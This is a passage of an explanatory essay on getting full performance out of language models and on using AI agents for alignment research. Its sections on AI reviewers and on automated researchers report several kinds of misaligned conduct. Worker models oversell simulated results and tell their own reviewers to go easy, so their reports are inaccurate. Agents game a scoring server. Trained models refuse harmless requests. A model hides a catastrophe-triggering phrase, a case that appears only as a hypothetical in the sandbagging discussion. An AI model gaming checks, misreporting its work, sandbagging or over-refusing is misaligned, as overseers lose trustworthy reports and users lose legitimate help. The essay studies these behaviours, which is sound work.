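The final version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) calls its experiment a stress test and warns against treating it as a measurement of ordinary conversations. It says the experiment probably understates the problem, because the simulated user always supplies every necessary fact and never gets confused or gives up. But a real user might also tell the model that it has guessed wrong. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticises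 the simulated user for letting wrong assumptions pass without comment. In the medical trial, too, simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people would do. Models clearly lose accuracy when instructions arrive in pieces, but the size of the loss in everyday use is uncertain.

### Tests of newer models

Laban and his team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. The models improved most in Python programming, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

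Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models, some of them small or old. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the whole task came in one message and 55.4% when it came in pieces. The table shows accuracy on the complete task, then on the split task, for the four newest models from large developers.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Database queries | Use of tools |
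|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% → 99% | 97% → 73% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 98% → 56% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |

These models have almost overcome the problem in programming, perhaps because developers have put so much work into coding assistants, which people use over many messages. They still do badly on the other tasks, though the database results may exaggerate the weakness. Seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% on the split version despite differing greatly in ability, so something about the test may be holding the scores down. Chen and colleagues also graded only the last reply, which is stricter than counting the best one.

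They then tested what happens when users change their minds or consider doing so. In one example, a user who is buying four bags suggests buying two, then decides to stay with four, so the right answer does not change. Rejected suggestions like this lowered accuracy by a further 8 percentage points, and accepted ones lowered it by 5.6. The wrong answers often included the rejected or outdated detail. A rejected suggestion lowered accuracy by 7.5 points even when the whole exchange was in a single message, so having many messages is not the only cause.

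### Who should supply what is missing?

Users can avoid some of these failures. When a conversation is going badly, Laban and colleagues advise starting a new one and putting everything into the first message. The user can ask the model to write out all the requirements so far, then paste the result into the new conversation. Starting over seems to work better than repeating the facts in the old conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6% when a last message repeated all the facts, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same list with no conversation before it, presumably because it had no earlier wrong answers to mislead it.

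This advice helps people who can tell which facts matter and when the model has gone wrong, but many people can't. Someone with a sudden severe headache may not think to mention a stiff neck. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason, and they argue that an AI system for patients will need the same skill. Models are still worse at it than experts. In the simulated psychiatric consultations of *MentalHospital* (2026), human experts scored 4.25 for interviewing, which reflects how efficiently they gathered information, and the best model scored 3.72.

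According to Liu and colleagues, a model might guess when it could ask because training for helpfulness tends to penalise evasive replies. The model learns to assume what a typical user would mean and to offer a provisional answer. They consider this strategy rational because users usually expect an immediate reply and dislike repeated questions. This is plausible, but they tested only simulated users and did not measure how much real users mind repeated questions.

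Whether a clarifying question is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to answer and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose answering takes the user 30 seconds and a wrong guess wastes five minutes. Asking then saves time on average if the model has more than a 10% chance of guessing wrong. A far smaller chance would justify the question if a wrong guess might send someone with a brain haemorrhage to bed. A wrong guess also wastes more than the time needed to correct it, because it can affect every later answer. But extra messages can also reduce accuracy. When Chen and colleagues added two messages that only clarified a requirement, average accuracy fell by 4.4 points. The user raised the matter in that test, so questions from the model might have a different effect.

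A model also has to know which facts it needs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) introduces a set of conversations that reveal one requirement at a time, each marked at the point where the model has enough information to answer. Eight people checked the conversations and found that some supposedly necessary details only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. Asking about these details would waste the user's time without improving the answer.

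Laban and colleagues warned models that the user would probably give incomplete instructions over several messages, but this raised scores by only about 1%. Training helped more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer until it had enough information, which raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. The improvement was almost as large when the training examples came from the small model itself, which suggests that it already had most of the ability it needed.

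Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that larger models and better training cannot close the gap on their own. They separate understanding a request from carrying it out:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C)

If a model correctly carries out 95% of the requests it understands, but understands only 60% of them, it will get about 57% right, assuming it never gets a misunderstood request right by luck. In one paper's test, GPT-5.2's score fell from about 91% with complete instructions to 48.5% with split ones. The paper attributes the drop to missing information, which it says no amount of reasoning can supply.

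This argument works for the first message, when the model lacks the facts, but it is much weaker for the last, by which time the user has supplied them all. Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, using general rules drawn from a few earlier examples, and this raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. The second model had no other facts about the task, so the conversations must have contained enough information to correct many of GPT-5.2's wrong answers. The newest models' programming results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that training cannot help. Most of the loss in these experiments therefore comes from the model's failure to use what the user has told it, and users should not be blamed for explaining things gradually.

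In the medical trial, users contributed more to the failure, both by leaving out symptoms and by overlooking correct suggestions. Clarifying questions could help with the omissions, but people would still have to recognise good advice and follow it. In the trial of Ada, people who first made the wrong decision switched to the right one only 37% of the time when the app gave it to them.

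## Can better methods bring out the missing performance?

A model may give a worse answer than it could, even when it has all the facts it needs. To get a better answer, people can reword the request, collect many answers and choose among them, split up the task, have a second AI review the work, or train the model further. The later methods in this list generally cost more. Almost all of them require a person or program that can tell a good answer from a bad one.

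### Changing the prompt

A new prompt takes almost no effort to try and can make a large difference, as Jo's reasoning scheme did with the car wash question. Working through a problem in writing also helps, because the model can build on each step. DeepSeek-R1 did this when it counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

Forcing a model to begin its answer with a particular word can improve its performance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Qwen3-4B-Base is a small open base model, meaning it has had pre-training but no later training. It got 10.0% of its answers right, which rose to 13.2% when the researchers forced every answer to begin with "Alright". The word contains no mathematics, but a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning always began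 that way and then reasoned at greater length. Starting with "Alright" probably makes the base model more likely to continue in the same style. The trained version also often writes "Wait" as it reasons, but inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the rest of its advantage.

Prompting works only if the model already has the ability and someone finds the right words. Telling which of two prompts is better also requires some questions with known answers. A prompt that helps one model can hinder the next. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that a strict checklist got more finished work out of Opus 4.5, but a very thorough one made Opus 4.6 do worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive checks. He also learned to avoid any hint of a deadline and to set budgets very high, since the models treated deadlines and limited budgets as reasons to stop early.

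### Taking many answers and choosing one

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds in only 1% of attempts, it needs 299. Generating that many answers is often practical, but a correct one is useful only if someone can identify it.

One way to choose is to take the most common answer. This requires no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time, a vote will usually pick the right answer when its mistakes are all different, but not when it makes one particular mistake 50% of the time. None of Sonnet 4.5's 20 answers to the bare car wash question chose driving, so a vote among them would not have chosen it either.

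Zhang and colleagues tested another method that needs no checker, called power sampling. It favours whole answers that the model already gives a high probability. They raised these probabilities to the fourth power, so an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. On 500 easier mathematics problems, the share of right answers rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, but the number of problems the model solved at least once in eight tries fell from 408 to 400. The model solved problems already within its ability more reliably, but the method gave no consistent benefit on the harder AIME problems.

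A checker can find rare right answers, but when they are very rare, even a fairly accurate checker may accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are right, and that the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts all 50 right ones and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about 51% of the accepted answers are right. If 1% of the model's answers are right, the checker accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, and the share that are right falls to about 17%.

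In general, if a share p of the answers is right and the checker passes a share f of the wrong ones:

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

| Right answers before checking | Right answers among those accepted, if the checker passes 5% of wrong ones | Right answers among those accepted, if it passes 1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
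| 5% | 51% | 84% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

The same checker is therefore much less useful on hard problems than on easy ones. Generating more answers doesn't change these percentages, because the numbers of accepted right and wrong answers grow in proportion. A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If it also passes 5% of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 51% to about 95% in the first example and from 17% to about 80% in the second. If both checks pass the same wrong answers, the second adds nothing.

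Keeping the answer with the highest score can make matters worse, because the AI may have cheated to produce the best-looking answer. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers' ratings sometimes tracked actual progress surprisingly poorly, partly because runs in which the AI cheated achieved less but looked better. He also thinks he saw more cheating when he ran many attempts and kept the best.

### Splitting up the task

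Greenblatt used one AI to plan large jobs. It divided each job into smaller tasks, gave them to worker AIs, reviewed their work and added a new task if something was missing. Smaller tasks usually kept the workers focused. Each new worker also started with an empty context, which helped because models tended to cut work short after taking in a lot of text. Sometimes several workers attempted the same task and a reviewer chose the best version. Differences between the versions helped show whether the task needed more work.

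Splitting up a task helps most when someone can check each part separately. If a task has ten parts and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right. If a test catches every failure and the model gets one more try at each failed part, the chance rises to about 98%. Without the test, the failures stay hidden until the end, and splitting up the task helps little.

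The parts also have to work together. In Greenblatt's unfinished conversion, the new functions might all have passed separate tests even though the program never used them. In research on an unsolved problem, the parts may not even be clear, and finding a useful way to divide the problem can be much of the work.

### Using a second AI as a reviewer

A second AI can review the first one's work when no automatic test exists. Greenblatt told his AI reviewers to be critical and not to trust the first AI's description of its work. In fairly simple cases, they gave a reasonable picture of the work. They noticed when the first AI had left out part of a job, and often reported that it had greatly oversold its results. They usually found blatant cheating too, especially if he had told them what kind to look for.

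When reviewers made mistakes, they tended to be too generous. Even those that noticed cheating often overstated how much the worker had achieved and understated how serious the cheating was. A persuasive account sometimes convinced a reviewer that a failed worker had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had described the exact type of cheating in advance. Workers that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews much less critical. Greenblatt attributes these failures to both gullible reviewers and misleading workers.

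Some dishonest reports are hard to catch because they are close to legitimate work. A model building a complete attack on a computer system, as security researchers do to test defences, may reasonably simulate one stage while it works on another. But Greenblatt found that models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a full success. He could usually prevent the worst cases by defining exactly what counted as cheating and having a reviewer check for it periodically, but milder exaggeration continued.

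Reviews may also become less informative when a project relies on them. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project if the agents running it had already used regular reviews to decide what to do next. He thinks the work had adapted to satisfy one kind of reviewer, which also made it more convincing to others.

In the cases where the problems were worst, Greenblatt estimates that his prompts, reviewers and other methods resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of a related one. These are one user's impressions rather than measurements. He had also adjusted the methods by hand to fit the particular problem, and he expects a general-purpose version would have done less well. A reviewer can show that work is bad, but somebody still has to get the model to produce better work. Research on scalable oversight aims to make such reviews more dependable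 by using AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

### Training models that hide an ability

Further training is the most expensive of these methods, and requires either good examples to imitate or a reliable way to score the model's attempts. Researchers rarely know which abilities a model has but isn't using, so it is hard to test how well training brings them out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models.

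In the programming version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek to write the best code it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the hidden skill without using the password. They ran the same experiment with mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining bugs in code.

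For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, repeated training on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject often restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

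The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, as examples, the locked models surpassed it but often remained far below their own hidden level. Adding more such answers did not close the gap. This is a problem for anyone trying to bring out abilities beyond those of the people or models supplying the examples.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without good examples. In one version, they trained the model on the best 64 of its 640 attempts in each round. After up to 50 rounds, it had regained most of its hidden skill at programming and explaining bugs. The method worked much less well in mathematics, because the model produced too few correct solutions to reward while it was imitating Pythia-1B.

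These models were small even in 2024, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The hidden skill was also probably easier to restore than a naturally hidden one would be, because the researchers had trained most of the models to do the task well and had added the locks by fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. When they trained tiny models with a lock from the start, restoring the skill took two to four times as many examples.

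### Carlsmith's hypothesis

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already proposed a more general idea in 2023, called the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if a model is not wildly superhuman, is capable of a task, and people can check whether it has done the task, then with rare exceptions they can get it to do the task using existing training techniques, such as fine-tuning. Although sandbagging is usually deliberate, the hypothesis also covers a model that does not know it has the ability.

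Carlsmith's example is a model that can break into a computer that nobody else knows how to break into. Only someone who had got in could make a blue banana appear on the screen, so people could recognise success without knowing how to achieve it, and reward the model whenever the banana appeared. If the hypothesis is true, people could find out what dangerous things a model can do, get useful safety work even from an uncooperative model, and use that work to check harder tasks. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis is true. He also considered a weaker version, limited to tasks that people can do themselves and so can demonstrate to the model.

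One objection to the hypothesis that people can train a model to do any task it is capable of is that it is either false or true by definition, depending on what "capable" means. If "capable" means that a little fine-tuning is enough to make the model do the task, the hypothesis is true by definition.

One way to avoid the circularity is to count a model as capable of a task if fine-tuning it on up to 1,000 good examples would work, even if nobody can write those examples. The claim that people can get the model to do the task then refers to a real effort, which might cost as much as 1% of pre-training. The hypothesis is no longer true by definition, because a model might be able to learn from examples that nobody knows how to provide. But it still needs to allow for ordinary mistakes. If researchers test a thousand abilities and put little effort into each, they will sometimes fail merely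 because they missed a good prompt.

A proposed counterexample is an output that a model almost never produces. Suppose a model has a secret phrase that signals other copies of it to cause a catastrophe. People could test a suspected phrase by giving it to another copy and watching what happened. But the model could keep the phrase secret by almost never producing it. If the probability of producing it is one in a trillion, a million attempts have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, and reinforcement learning cannot reward an output that never appears. Nobody has shown that a model would have such a phrase, and it is debatable whether keeping it secret would count as sandbagging. But the example shows that being able to check an output is not enough if the search never finds it. The locked models had a milder form of this problem with mathematics.

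A model that deliberately hides an ability takes a risk if people might know how to do the task, because they could train it on demonstrations. That training might also change the goals that led the model to hide the ability. The model could be much more confident that nobody knows its secret phrase than that nobody knows how to do the task. Greenblatt and Roger think their experiment supports Carlsmith's hypothesis for many tasks, but they expect the hypothesis to be false in general.

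Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes further limits on what training can bring out. Good demonstrations are expensive, and the best way for a model to do a task may differ from the way a person does it. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model that imitated the experts might do worse. A model might also recognise that a person wrote the demonstrations, imitate them during training and behave differently when it produces its own text. One remedy is to insert human-written passages at irregular points in the model's own answers.

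Reinforcement learning has different weaknesses. If graders can't tell the model's best work from something worse, training doesn't penalize the worse work. A model might also avoid promising strategies, so that training never rewards them. People can counter this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it, but they have to think of the strategy first. Tests with locked models can show that training restores performance researchers have already seen, but they can't reveal an ability that nobody has observed. In Redwood Research's view, developers have to establish by experiment how well these methods work.

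### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers also disagree about whether successful reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable. Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores attempts at problems with checkable answers.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. The models had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when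 each had 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 10% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

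Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that the model loses the ability to find some others. The base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model solved, and it gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. They also tested distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model, by contrast, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

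In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that base models reach many of their right answers through faulty reasoning. They had an AI judge check the reasoning of one 32-billion-parameter model before and after training. When they counted only right answers with sound reasoning, the trained version did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

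They also prove that scoring only the final answer can still encourage sound reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose that sound reasoning gets the right answer 90% of the time, faulty reasoning gets it 20% of the time, and 10% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. The average score is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.27. Sound attempts score above this on average and faulty ones below it, so the training makes sound reasoning more likely. This explains how a model's reasoning can improve, but it doesn't show that the improved reasoning is new to the model.

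Lucky answers probably don't explain all of Yue and colleagues' result. They read the base model's solutions to the 25 school mathematics problems that it could solve but rarely did, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

### Evidence from 2026

Some later experiments support the view that the training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts, but it was already right in 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were well within its reach. In the same experiments, short training mainly taught the model to present its answers properly,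 while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many of a trained model's choices account for its advantage over the base model. At each step, they compared the two models' preferred tokens. They used the trained model's token where the two differed and the base model's choice everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the combination recovered 90.5% of the improvement in average success.

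| AIME problems | Average success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens affected much of the text that followed, because the base model continued from them, and its answers became almost twice as long. This shows that a base model can carry out most of a good solution once something else makes a few decisions for it, but those decisions may be the difficult part. The combination solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. A model can therefore become more reliable without losing as much variety as the trained model did, though this method is impractical because it runs two models at every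 step.

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which outputs a model was likely to produce but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The finding covers only arithmetic errors, and other kinds of reasoning might change more.

Other results suggest that the training does add something. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training, as well as the total number solved. Some problems that the model had initially failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. The total still fell because the model lost the ability to solve an even larger number of problems, so a fall in the total doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. When the researchers trained only on the hardest problems, the total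 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A sceptic could still say that the base model might have solved the new problems with a few thousand more attempts.

The losses may come from training on too few attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that on borderline problems, training can commit a model to a wrong approach before a rare correct solution appears. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, for example, there is an 85% chance that eight attempts will all be wrong.

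*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that a model can acquire a new complex skill by becoming more reliable at simple ones. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 60% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but it almost never got all ten right in the same attempt. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on what "can" means, though it is new for a user who asks only once.

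In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught models to solve artificial problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or in a mixture of both ways. Reinforcement learning then helped the models apply what they had learned on problems of 2–5 steps to problems of 6–9 steps. Models that knew only one way of reasoning did not discover the other, and they stopped improving. Models that had learned both did better because reinforcement learning taught them which to use.

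These findings are consistent if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what a model can nearly do already. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly reports that reinforcement learning mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. Yue and colleagues' data are strong evidence that much of the improvement in their models came from using existing abilities more dependably, but their broader claim that the training adds no new reasoning now looks too strong.

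Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the training that large companies give their best models may have different effects. The experiments also used problems whose answers a program could check, so the results may not apply to work such as writing an essay on an unsolved question.

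## How well has AI done when set to work on safety research?

Only about 600 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, according to estimates in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, and AI companies want AI to do more of this work. OpenAI and Anthropic already use models to study the inner workings of other models, monitor their reasoning and spot misuse. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether agents could also come up with methods, run experiments and interpret the results. The agents did very well when a program could score their results, but badly when they had to decide for themselves what a good result would be.

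### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem with two models, using the weaker one in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. They hope that the strong model will end up better than its teacher. The usual measure is the "performance gap recovered":

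PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the strong model has recovered three-quarters of the gap, so the score is 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The two models being trained were small and had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each agent proposed methods, ran experiments and shared its findings and code with the others. It submitted its predictions to a server that held the right answers and returned only a score.

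Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Some of their methods were simple. One trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68.

The comparison favors the agents because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, which let them adjust their methods to the test, so 0.97 is probably too high.

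Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging code. The human-tuned methods had scored about half as much on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at judging code. It relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

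Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method had scored 0.78 on the original task, but it improved Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they failed to elicit what Sonnet 4 knew because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two replies. One failed attempt doesn't rule out the agents' methods working on large models, but so far there is no evidence that they do.

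The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But they had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

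### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a task closer to the everyday work of an AI company, which was to train unwanted behaviour out of a model. They chose ten kinds of failure that researchers already know how to measure:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
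| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or web page |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Says something it believes is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
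| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of the goal and neglects what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model with plenty of room for improvement. Other AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agent then started again, using what all five had learned. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers.

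Each failure had three to five of these benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. If it achieves nothing on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. The agents therefore had to find methods that helped on every benchmark.

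The researchers then ran tests that the agents had not been optimising for. They had kept one benchmark secret for each failure. The secret benchmark for prompt injection, for example, had the model work as an agent with tools, which the visible benchmarks did not. The agents' top method beat the original model on all ten secret benchmarks. When an AI auditor invented new situations and questioned the models for up to five turns, the trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

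With the improvements, the model's measured ability to follow instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow precise instructions, but this check could miss a drop of about 11 to 13 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper had "Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" in its title. The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the experiment better.

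About three-quarters of the agents' 1,601 methods used text that the small model itself had written. Since these methods had no better answers from a stronger model to copy, the small models could probably already behave well some of the time and the training made them do so more often, which would make much of the agents' success a matter of elicitation.

### The comparison with human researchers

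Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The contributors had up to eight hours to develop each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. Chen's team turned each idea into a working method and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. For three of them, every human idea either failed to score above zero or failed the check for damage to other abilities.

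The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value. The secret benchmarks show that the agents' methods worked, but not how large their advantage would be if people could also test and revise their ideas.

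For deception, the agents' best method resembled the best human idea. Both trained the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. The agents' method also used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything it was told. A person might well have added these pairs after seeing a first version fail. The agents' method closed 82% of the gap.

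Agents given a human idea to start from did about as well, on average, as agents that chose their own direction, with 30 runs of each. But both groups had read the same published research, most of it presumably by people, so this doesn't show that the agents could do without human ideas.

### Why one benchmark was not enough

The agents' methods worked more widely only when the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise for a single prompt injection test, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

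In a repeat of the experiment, three teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but its best method made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks it had not optimised for.

Every benchmark has its own quirks, such as a common format or a particular kind of trick, and a model can learn to respond to these without getting better at resisting attacks in general. A model can also score better by refusing more. On two of the jailbreak benchmarks, the methods that closed most of the gap worked by making the model refuse far more requests, including harmless ones. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the researchers required at least 58%. Using several benchmarks with different formats and tricks makes these shortcuts less useful, and a separate test of harmless requests detects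 a model that refuses everything.

### Cheating, and a test on a larger model

Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the record of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In 10, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure. It was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked, and the researchers excluded it.

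The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may have missed cases. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an AI that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the tests themselves.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% in an AI audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

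This is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. The audit also covered only ten failures, so it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's full training. But unlike Wen and colleagues' trial with Sonnet 4, the result is an early sign that such methods may be useful for large commercial models.

### Open-ended research

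*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that no program could score. Two groups of researchers had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. Each group gave an agent the main question of its paper without revealing the findings. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

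One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to safety research. The other, a more general problem, was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did very well in Chen and colleagues' main experiment.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

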